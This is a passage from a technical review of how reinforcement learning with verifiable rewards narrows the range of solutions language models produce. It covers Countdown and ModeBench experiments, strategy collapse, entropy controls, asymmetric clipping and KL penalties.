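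This implies that narrowing spreads between problems. A problem contributes nothing to the update while all its rollouts are wrong, and the KL penalty contributes nothing while the model still matches its base model. So if each problem's updates affected only that problem, the model would behave exactly like the base model on a problem until its first success there. The number of problems solved at least once would then follow the base model's curve, apart from luck in sampling. Since the trained model fell behind, something it learned on solved problems must have changed its behaviour on unsolved ones. Its early lead must also have come from transfer between problems, presumably of useful habits, so transfer helped on balance early in training and hurt later.

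This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the harmful part of the transfer is a loss of variety. The evidence for that is the count of distinct answers, which is weaker. Each model's average appears to cover the problems that model had not yet solved, so the two averages cover different sets of problems. Trying fewer wrong answers is also not necessarily a loss, since a model that had learned to rule out absurd answers would show the same decline. Narrowing is still the most likely explanation because the model solved fewer problems as well as trying fewer answers.

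### Counting every solution in Countdown

The Countdown puzzle lets researchers look more closely at which solutions a model stops using. The player gets a target and three or four numbers, and must reach the target with basic arithmetic, using each number once. A program can list every solution, so researchers can measure the share that a model finds. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, call this share coverage and measure it over 320 samples per problem. They count expressions as the same solution if they differ only in the order or grouping of additions or multiplications.

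They also group solutions by the first number and the first operation, a pair they call the entrance. For example, 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and they share an entrance because both start with "4 ×". The 150 test problems had 379 usable entrances, about 2.5 per problem.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B themselves using PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network predicts the reward. They also evaluated public checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They tested these checkpoints on 135 problems, after removing any that might have been in the run's training data.

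| Run | Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO | step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO | step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO | step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO | step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO | step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run. Both percentages start from an early checkpoint, not from the base model. In the PPO run, the base model's coverage was only 0.097, slightly below the final model's, because fewer than 3% of its responses had a valid format. The first 50 steps therefore made many solutions visible, largely by teaching the format, and the next 225 removed two thirds of them. The 67% is a loss from a peak, and nobody knows how many solutions the base model would have found if it had known the format. (Zhou and Li describe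 the rise in pass@1 after step 50 as more than fiftyfold, but their own figures give a factor of less than six.)

Coverage fell partly because the model stopped solving some problems altogether. To measure narrowing within problems separately, Zhou and Li looked at the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275. On these, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737, but coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286, meaning the model found about half as many solutions as before.

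### The first step of a solution

A model can stop producing a solution because it no longer starts that solution or because it starts and then goes wrong. To see which happened, Zhou and Li took 1,530 correct solutions written by their solver program and measured the probability the PPO model assigned to each token at steps 25 and 275. Up to the first operator, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. After that point, it fell by 0.28 per token, a sixteenth as much. In the GRPO run, the two drops were 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11.

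The ratios overstate how much of the change happens at the entrance, because the entrance is only about two tokens long and the rest of the solution is about eleven. Over whole solutions in the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 8.5 before the first operator and by 3.1 after it, so the entrance accounts for nearly three quarters of the decline.

Some of the measured shift probably reflects a change in how responses begin rather than in which calculation comes first. At the early GRPO checkpoint, the model already gave each entrance token in the solver's texts a probability of about one in a thousand, yet it found 93% of the usable entrances in free sampling. A choice among a few numbers and four operations can't explain such low probabilities, so the solver's texts must have opened in a way the model rarely does.

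In a more direct test, Zhou and Li supplied the entrance by beginning the model's response with words such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it finish. At the end of the PPO run, this raised the rate of correct solutions with the chosen entrance from 0.018 to 0.212. The size of the increase isn't very informative, because the test forces the model through that entrance and because the plain opening used for comparison had itself cut the model's overall success rate to 0.060. But only about 7% of the possible ways to continue from a given entrance reach the target, so 0.212 is well above chance. On 359 matched entrances, the model's completion rate was also 10.7 percentage points higher at step 275 than at step 50, so its ability to finish solutions had improved even as it used fewer entrances.

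This asymmetry makes sense if the solutions share the model's weights. Arithmetic is much the same whichever entrance the model uses, so practice with the most likely entrance also helps with the others. But the probabilities of the entrances must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the rest less likely.

Training preserves some alternatives better than others. Zhou and Li identified 28 entrances that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given these entrances, the final model completed 53% of the solutions, compared with 48% at step 50. For a broader set of 276 unused entrances on other problems, the rate was 8.7%.

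The GRPO run showed a smaller effect. Supplying an entrance raised the chance of a correct solution of the chosen kind from 0.104 to 0.188. It lowered the chance of any correct answer from 0.434 to 0.354, but nearly all of that drop came from responses that broke the required format.

### Recovering lost solutions

If the final model can still complete solutions that it no longer starts, a small change to its weights might bring some of them back. Zhou and Li replaced the weights in layers 20 to 28 of the final PPO model with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. On 100 held-out problems with 64 samples each, coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, a gain of 37%. Pass@1 went from 0.278 to 0.305, an increase small enough to be chance, but accuracy did not visibly fall.

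Other repairs involved a trade-off or did little. Taking half the samples from each checkpoint raised coverage to 0.211 but cut pass@1 to 0.161. Asking for a different method in the prompt added about 0.014 to coverage. Zhou and Li say that raising the sampling temperature recovers only a little coverage, which is true of the modest increase in their main comparison. In a wider sweep with 320 samples per problem, the highest temperature they tried raised coverage to 0.194 and lowered pass@1 from about 0.28 to 0.24. A higher temperature can therefore recover a good deal of breadth for a user who accepts more wrong answers.

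Zhou and Li argue that mixing weights worked because it reopened unused entrances. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since the mixed layers affect every token in a response. Zhou and Li also tested this repair only in the PPO run, a single run with one rollout per problem and no KL penalty. GRPO normally uses several rollouts per problem and often includes a KL penalty.

A model of this size can learn to solve Countdown problems with much less narrowing than GRPO caused, though at moderately lower accuracy. Zhou and Li also trained the GRPO run's starting model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given solutions. With up to four listed solutions per training problem, the SFT model reached a pass@1 of 0.333 and a coverage of 0.709, compared with 0.429 and 0.268 for the final GRPO model. The comparison favours SFT, because the solver supplied solutions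 that the GRPO model had to find for itself.

Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li compared the first calculation in each response. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six benchmarks before and after RLVR. Pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510, and the entropy of the distribution over first calculations fell by 30%. In one problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. In 64 attempts, the trained model never worked backwards, and it set up the same kind of equation 53 times.

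The loss was much smaller in OLMo-3, another 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers had applied SFT and preference training before RLVR. RLVR raised its pass@1 from 0.508 to 0.613 and reduced the same entropy by about 10%. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but strong narrowing at the first step evidently does not always occur.

### Five domains with countable solutions

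Countdown is only one kind of task, and its solutions are all arithmetic. The ModeBench tasks of d'Aliberti and colleagues cover five domains, at five levels of difficulty:

| Domain | Task | What distinguishes two correct modes | Average number of known modes, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | complete a partly coloured graph | the colours assigned | 6.3 |
| Countdown | reach a target from given numbers | the calculation | 4.5 |
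| Python | write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the list of divisors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | choose operations from a menu to solve an equation | the sequence of equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | choose ingredients within nutritional limits | the set of ingredients | 18.2 |

In Countdown and MathIR, the modes are different ways of reaching the same result, while in the other three domains they are different results. The training prompts included an instruction to answer without any written reasoning, so the experiments don't measure variety in long chains of thought.

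For the main test of narrowing, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 384 problems per domain, with 16 rollouts per problem and eight passes through the data. They used the objectives GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, the last of which gives successes more weight when they are rare. They ran each combination of domain and objective five times. On 128 held-out problems, PCMD (the chance that two correct responses use different modes) was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations.

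The change was sharpest in Python. The untrained model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, the lowest count was 22.

Training also changes which problems have the two correct responses needed to calculate PCMD, so the averages before and after training may cover different problems. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on graph colouring and PantryPlan, using 64 new responses per problem and only the problems that qualified both before and after training. Dr. GRPO reduced PCMD in all 30 runs, across models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. This is the study's strongest evidence that the training itself reduced diversity.

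The size of the reduction depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the domains where it could be measured, PCMD fell by about 99% in the smallest model and by 51–65% in the two larger ones. Some of the smallest model's runs went beyond favouring one solution and broke down. In Python, its eight responses to a problem were almost all different texts at the start, but by the end all eight were identical for every problem in every run. Only 1.5% of rollout groups during training had contained both correct and incorrect responses. Such a model has almost nothing left to learn from, so its near-total loss of diversity is a poor guide to what RLVR does in a healthy run.

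### Concentration in leading models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With minor formatting errors corrected, the models answered almost every problem on the first three levels, but they rarely varied their solutions. Average PCMD ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.226. This is the diversity one would get from 1.17 to 1.47 equally likely modes.

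Taking many more samples helped little. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol and counted the different correct modes:

| Domain | Average modes found in 512 responses, by level | Average modes known to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.5, 2.6, 1.7 | about 6 at the easiest level |
| Python | 3.8, 1.4, 1.3 | 222, 336, 355 |
| MathIR | 1.9, 1.0, 1.0 | at least 5 |
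| PantryPlan | between 4.9 and 6.9 | 16 to 17 |

These figures describe only finished models, so they can't show that RLVR caused the concentration. Pretraining, imitation of written examples and preference training could each have narrowed a commercial model before RLVR began. Isolating the effect of RLVR would require comparing the same model just before and just after that stage, as in the experiments with small models. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570, but it can't substitute for the missing earlier version because it solved only 27% of its problems and differs from the leading models in nearly every respect.

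The results also depend on the prompt and on whether explicit reasoning is turned on. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint about the order of operations from the MathIR prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost 0.9 more modes per eight correct responses. Turning off explicit reasoning raised Grok 4.3's PCMD from 0.154 to 0.364 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.226 to 0.145. A model could also repeat one colouring because it reasons through the options in a fixed order, a habit that might equally have come from RLVR or from textbooks.

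### Loss of strategies and sudden drops in accuracy

In most of these experiments, accuracy stayed steady or rose while variety fell, but in some runs performance eventually declined. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their easy problems and found it worse overall after 700 steps than after 100. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report more abrupt failures in Qwen and Phi models, whose accuracy rose for a while and then dropped sharply. This happened with GRPO, with two of its variants, and with GRPO plus a KL penalty or a closely related method. They argue that the loss of strategies causes the drop.

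Their definition of a strategy depends on how responses react to training and ignores what the responses say. For a response i, let U_i be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's weights, meaning the direction in which to move the weights to make the response likelier. If an update reinforces response j with advantage A_j and learning rate η, the log-probability of response i changes by approximately

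$$\Delta \log \pi(i) \approx \eta A_j K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = U_i \cdot U_j$$

When K_ij is positive, reinforcing one response also makes the other more likely, but when it is near zero, the two barely affect each other. Roughly, two responses belong to the same strategy if K_ij is positive and updates on every other response in the sample change their probabilities in nearly the same way. A strategy is thus a group of responses whose probabilities rise or fall together during training. Computing K_ij for responses to two different problems would measure the transfer that Song and colleagues inferred from their curves.

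Huang and colleagues tested whether such groups correspond to methods a person would recognize by having another language model label the methods in correct solutions to competition problems. Pairs of responses using the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs using different methods. The labels are therefore a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for strategies.

The theoretical argument combines two results. One states that, under conditions on the learning rate and response length, RLVR soon puts almost all of a problem's probability on a single strategy, provided accuracy hasn't already collapsed. The other sets a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy:

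$$|S| \ge C \, m \, N^{P-\gamma}$$

Here |S| is the total number of usable strategies over N test problems, P is accuracy and m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem has at the start. The term γ is the share of problems for which some response gives the correct answer to a different problem, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Huang and colleagues conclude that training keeps reducing the number of strategies until it falls below the minimum, and accuracy must then drop.

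The bound alone doesn't force a collapse. With Huang and colleagues' estimate of m = 4, a 30-problem test, an accuracy of 43%, C = 1 and γ = 0, the minimum is about 17 strategies in total. A model with one strategy per problem would exceed that, with 30, if we count strategies separately for each problem, as the definition suggests. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a model can lose only a small part of the entropy over its strategies and still work. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved nearly every graph-colouring problem while giving almost the same colouring each time. The comparison is loose, however, because one ModeBench mode could contain several strategies as Huang and colleagues define them.

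Tracking strategies directly during training would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). It replaces U_i with v_i, the gradient with respect to the scores that the model computes for each possible next token:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i v_i \right\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

The index is about 1 if the gradients of the G rollouts in a group are unrelated, and G if they are identical. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.013, which is three standard deviations above normal for two models before RLVR. With 16 rollouts whose gradients have equal length, this corresponds to an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001, so the alarm responds to very slight alignment. In the GRPO run they show, the index passed the threshold early in training, well before its final surge and the drop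 in accuracy.

An early warning helps someone supervising a run, but it doesn't show what caused the later drop in accuracy. If a model drifted into repetitive or malformed text, its rollouts would become more alike and its accuracy would fall, without either change causing the other. A warning from the index also doesn't mean that accuracy will fall. Huang and colleagues treat GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question, as an exception where concentration need not reduce accuracy. They reason that, with so few possible answers, γ is close to 1 and the minimum number of strategies no longer applies.

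The best causal evidence comes from Mesh Learning, the paper's own training method, which prompts the model with several strategies and restrains any that grows faster than the others. Runs with Mesh Learning kept a low index and avoided the drop, while the prompts alone gave little or no improvement. This supports the idea that balancing strategies matters. But the balancing term also compares the model's correct responses with those of its pre-RLVR version, which may stabilize training in other ways.

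A cleaner test would remove variety without otherwise disrupting training, then check whether accuracy fell. A pair of ModeBench runs on MathIR comes close. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with MaxRL, and its pass@8 rose from 0.227 to 0.365 before falling to zero and staying there. In a matched run that also kept training on stored correct solutions, pass@8 reached 0.744, but PCMD was only 0.017, so the successful model also had almost no variety in its solutions. This is only one pair of runs.

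## What entropy controls and KL penalties can and cannot prevent

The two standard ways to restrain narrowing during RLVR are to keep the model uncertain about its next token and to add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Both affect solution modes only indirectly. Token entropy measures uncertainty about individual tokens, and the KL penalty measures the overall distance between the two models, so both can stay within the intended range while the model stops using some of its solutions.

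### Why updates lower token entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that token entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and then declined towards zero across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

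Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which tokens it reinforces. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which is an entropy of 0.50. If an update raises the likelier token to 0.85, the entropy falls to 0.42. If the update moves the same amount of probability to the rarer token, the entropy rises to 0.56. For a model with a separate score for each token, Cui and colleagues derive the general rule

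$$H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage of token a. The covariance is positive when the likelier tokens also tend to have the higher advantages, and entropy then falls. Under the natural gradient the factor π(a) in front of the advantage drops out, but the conclusion is the same.

A model whose confident choices are usually right therefore loses entropy as it learns. To test the rule, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and measured the covariance over whole responses instead of tokens. The covariance closely followed the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was also larger on easy problems, where the likeliest responses are more often correct. Part of the fall in entropy is thus an ordinary result of learning, but entropy can still fall too far. *Revisiting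 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy.

### The law linking entropy to accuracy

Within each run, Cui and colleagues could predict accuracy R from entropy H with a simple formula:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.75, accuracy would be 0.30 at an entropy of 0.4, 0.42 at 0.1 and 0.45 at zero. A model that started at 0.4 and lost three quarters of its initial entropy could therefore gain only about three more percentage points. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error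 of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve.

The good fit doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also limit the law to runs without entropy controls, and note that studies using other models or training data from other sources have found different patterns.

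The pattern did not hold under their own interventions. They first tried the classical remedy, an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for uncertainty. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the other runs. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but reduced accuracy.

KL-Cov, which penalizes changes only at the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, was more successful. For Qwen2.5-7B, these were the top 0.2% of tokens. So few tokens can matter because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. At the first training step, the average contribution was 0.003, while the top 0.2% averaged 3.1. Without those tokens, the average would have been slightly negative, and entropy would have tended to rise. When entropy in the plain GRPO run had leveled off, entropy with KL-Cov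 was more than ten times higher. Compared with plain GRPO, KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

These results show that a model can keep much more entropy and still become more accurate. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and accuracy, and they left open whether a best level exists. They also measured accuracy rather than the variety of correct solutions.

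### Asymmetric clipping

The most widely copied entropy control is a change to the clipping rule, which *DAPO* introduced under the name Clip-Higher. The rule works on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model produced the rollout:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

DAPO makes 16 updates from each batch of rollouts. At the first update, the model hasn't changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. As the updates continue, tokens in correct rollouts become more likely. Under the usual setting, a token in a correct rollout stops contributing to that batch's updates once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in an incorrect rollout stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8.

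The upper clipping limit restricts the reinforcement of rare tokens that led to a correct answer, but not of very common ones. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops receiving direct reinforcement at 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible. In the DAPO runs, the tokens that hit the limit did have low probabilities, under 0.2 on average.

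Clip-Higher raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The rare token's probability can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128. The difference compounds over many batches. A token that gained the maximum from every batch would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The limit is soft, since updates to other tokens can push a token's probability past it. The developers did not reduce the lower limit because that would let updates push tokens' probabilities towards zero, and the model would then stop sampling those tokens.

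With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and AIME accuracy rose from 36% to 38%, a small part of the full system's improvement from 30% to 50%. The developers added their changes in only one order, so the effect of Clip-Higher alone is uncertain.

Later results with Clip-Higher are mixed. When Cui and colleagues added it to GRPO, average accuracy barely changed for their 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 45.8% to 47.2% for the larger one. The larger model improved from 21.8% to 35.6% on the 2024 AIME but fell from 84.2% to 77.2% on the easier MATH-500. Entropy and accuracy both rose early in training, but the runs then became unstable and accuracy declined. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that training a Llama model on mathematics crashed with the 1.28 limit, and they went back to 1.2. Even when the wider limit works as intended, it helps only tokens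 that appear in correct rollouts, so it gives no direct help to a solution that the model has stopped sampling.

### Varied wording, fewer answers

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether high token entropy keeps solutions varied. They sampled 32 responses per problem on five mathematics benchmarks and calculated the entropy of the next token and of the final answers. Answer entropy is zero if all 32 responses give the same answer and grows as they spread over more answers.

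| Trained model | Token entropy, before and after | Answer entropy, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |

In ProRL and DAPO-32B, token entropy rose while the variety of answers fell by half or more. Both training runs used asymmetric clipping, and ProRL's also used a KL penalty. Skywork and AceReason started from the same model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy and slightly more varied answers than AceReason. Token entropy was therefore a poor guide to answer variety, both within a run and between models.

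Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may raise token entropy by adding points where the model has to choose. This could apply to DAPO-32B, whose responses became three and a half times as long, but it doesn't fit ProRL, whose responses became almost 40% shorter.

Like a count of distinct answers, answer entropy falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, even if it loses none of its solution methods. A rough calculation suggests that higher accuracy explains only part of the fall. If answer entropy had shrunk in proportion to the error rate, it would have fallen from 1.61 to about 1.1 in DAPO-32B and from 1.30 to about 1.0 in ProRL. It actually fell to 0.61 and 0.66, so the wrong answers had probably become less varied too.

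### Why random rewards can raise scores

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines two earlier findings. Agarwal and colleagues improved models' scores by training them to be more certain, without checking any answers. Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random, and Qwen mathematics models improved greatly on MATH-500. These findings are hard to reconcile because training for certainty suppresses exploration, while random rewards contain nothing to exploit.

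When rewards are assigned by coin flip, correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so the rewards don't favour correct answers on average. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from training with these rewards to the clipping rule, which lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. If a model had seen the test problems in pretraining, making its most likely responses even likelier could lead it to give memorized answers more often.

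To test whether clipping causes the gains, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards several times each with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, so clipping can't be the source of the gains. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because under coin-flip rewards the ordinary part is noise that averages out, while even a small effect from clipping could build up over many steps if it were consistent.

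Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no fixed causal effect on performance.

Chen and colleagues give a convincing account of why training for certainty sometimes works. Such training makes a model give its most likely answers more often. This helps when those answers are mostly right, as with a strong model on easy problems, and hurts when they are mostly wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with coin-flip rewards on moderately difficult problems, but when they trained it on past AIME problems instead, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. Two stronger models did improve when trained on the AIME problems.

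The explanation for random rewards is less complete. Chen and colleagues calculate how much advantage the correct responses in a group lose when coin flips replace true rewards. In a group of 16 with 8 correct, true rewards would give the correct responses a total advantage of 4 (before dividing by the standard deviation). Coin flips would give them 0 on average, with a typical fluctuation of 1. With 14 correct, the total would be 1.75 under true rewards and would still average 0 under coin flips, with a typical fluctuation of 0.66. A strong model therefore loses less signal and receives less noise. But the average signal is still zero, so the calculation explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, not why they would improve it.

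Chen and colleagues also argue that memorized test answers don't account for the gains. A small Qwen mathematics model that may have seen MATH-500 didn't improve much, so memorization alone isn't enough. Memorization could still have contributed, though, because one model that did improve was a Llama model whose base and teacher models both showed signs of having seen that benchmark. Oertell and colleagues, whom they cite, doubt the effect itself and attribute the reported gains partly to how researchers ran the evaluations.

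### The ideal solution under a KL penalty

A KL penalty looks more promising than an entropy control because it refers to the base model's own distribution, which includes the solutions worth keeping. For one problem, training with the penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π_ref is the base model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a little probability to response y changes J at a rate of r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would increase J. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

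$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this maximum is unique and that every response with some probability under the base model keeps some.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/λ), leaves the wrong ones alone and then rescales everything, so the proportions among correct responses don't change. If the base model uses one method three times as often as another among its correct responses, so does the ideal solution. PCMD (the chance that two correct responses use different modes) therefore stays the same.

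The success rate p goes up on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails:

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.25, the odds of success rise by a factor of e⁴, about 54.6. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. These rise to 54.6 to 99, which is a success rate of about 0.36.

| Base model's success rate | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
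|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.36 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 | more than 0.999 |

The ideal solution raises every success rate, so it also raises pass@k at every k. If a trained model loses problems that the base model could solve, or falls behind it when both get many attempts, the cause must be some difference between real training and this calculation.

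### Why real runs depart from the ideal

Many runs use no KL penalty or a very weak one. *DAPO* dropped it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Cui and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero by default, and Li and colleagues used a weight of λ = 0.01 in their standard KL runs.

For any positive λ, the ideal model produces solutions in the right proportions, but a small λ gives training little incentive to reach it. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus λ times the KL divergence between the current model and the ideal one. If training eliminates a solution mode that makes up 40% of the ideal model's correct responses, the divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. At λ = 0.01, this lowers the objective by 0.005, the same as a drop of half a percentage point in the success rate. Eliminating a mode that makes up 1% of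 correct responses lowers it by only 0.0001. The noise in a training run can easily hide differences this small.

A stronger penalty can reduce accuracy, as Cui and colleagues saw. Li and colleagues found that their model no longer did better than one trained with DAPO when λ was above 0.02. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. This describes training in practice well, although the exact optimum keeps the base model's proportions among equally rewarded solutions at any penalty strength.

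GRPO also makes the penalty uneven across problems, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty. This has roughly the effect of halving λ at a success rate of 50% and cutting it to a tenth at 1%. The penalty is therefore weakest on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. The penalty's implementation matters too. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to weight each version of the penalty when rollouts come from an older copy of the model, so that the update follows the exact gradient of the intended objective.

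Finite sampling weakens the KL penalty when a solution is close to disappearing. The standard penalty is estimated from the model's own rollouts, so a solution that appears in none of them gets no direct correction. Even with exact gradients, the pull on a solution's score is proportional to its current probability. If the base model gave a solution a probability of 0.2, the pull back towards that value is almost a hundred times weaker at 0.0001 than at 0.1. Training can therefore lose a solution by chance before the penalty has time to restore it.

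The formula also treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. If working backwards fails on most training problems, updates that discourage it there may also do so on the few problems where no other method succeeds. The KL penalty sums the divergence over the training problems only, so a large gain on many problems can outweigh a total loss on one.

### Reverse and forward KL

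Some researchers blame the type of penalty instead. The standard penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the current model's responses. *Forward* KL averages over the base model's responses:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose the base model gives solution A a probability of 0.8 and solution B 0.2. If training reduces B to 0.0001, the reverse KL is 0.22 and the forward KL is 1.34. If B falls to one in a hundred million, the reverse KL stays at 0.22, while the forward KL rises to 3.2 and keeps growing without limit as B approaches zero. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". Li and colleagues name reverse KL as a primary cause of narrowing in RLVR, and *Beyond Mode Collapse*, by Li, Li and colleagues, makes a similar diagnosis.

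GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Either type of penalty defines a target distribution, and they argue that its shape matters more than the textbook labels. The target depends on the rewards, the base model, and the type and strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak and rewards are equal, both common in RLVR, they find that both types tend to give targets concentrated on few responses.

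For reverse KL, the explainer *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026) uses the ideal solution to compare any two responses, y and z. Written as a ratio, the result is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)} = e^{(r(y)-r(z))/\lambda}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty with weight λ = 0.01 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, so a correct solution that was a hundred times rarer than another remains so. The optimum under forward KL also preserves this imbalance, because it multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

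This argument is compatible with the finding that the ideal solution loses nothing, because GX-Chen and colleagues use "mode collapse" for a target that concentrates on few responses, even if the base model was equally lopsided among its correct ones. Narrowing relative to the base model needs a further cause. Their argument does show that a perfectly optimized KL penalty can't make a model's correct solutions more varied than they were at the start. To make them more varied, they change the target itself, and they report that this works with either type of KL, while either type fails without it.

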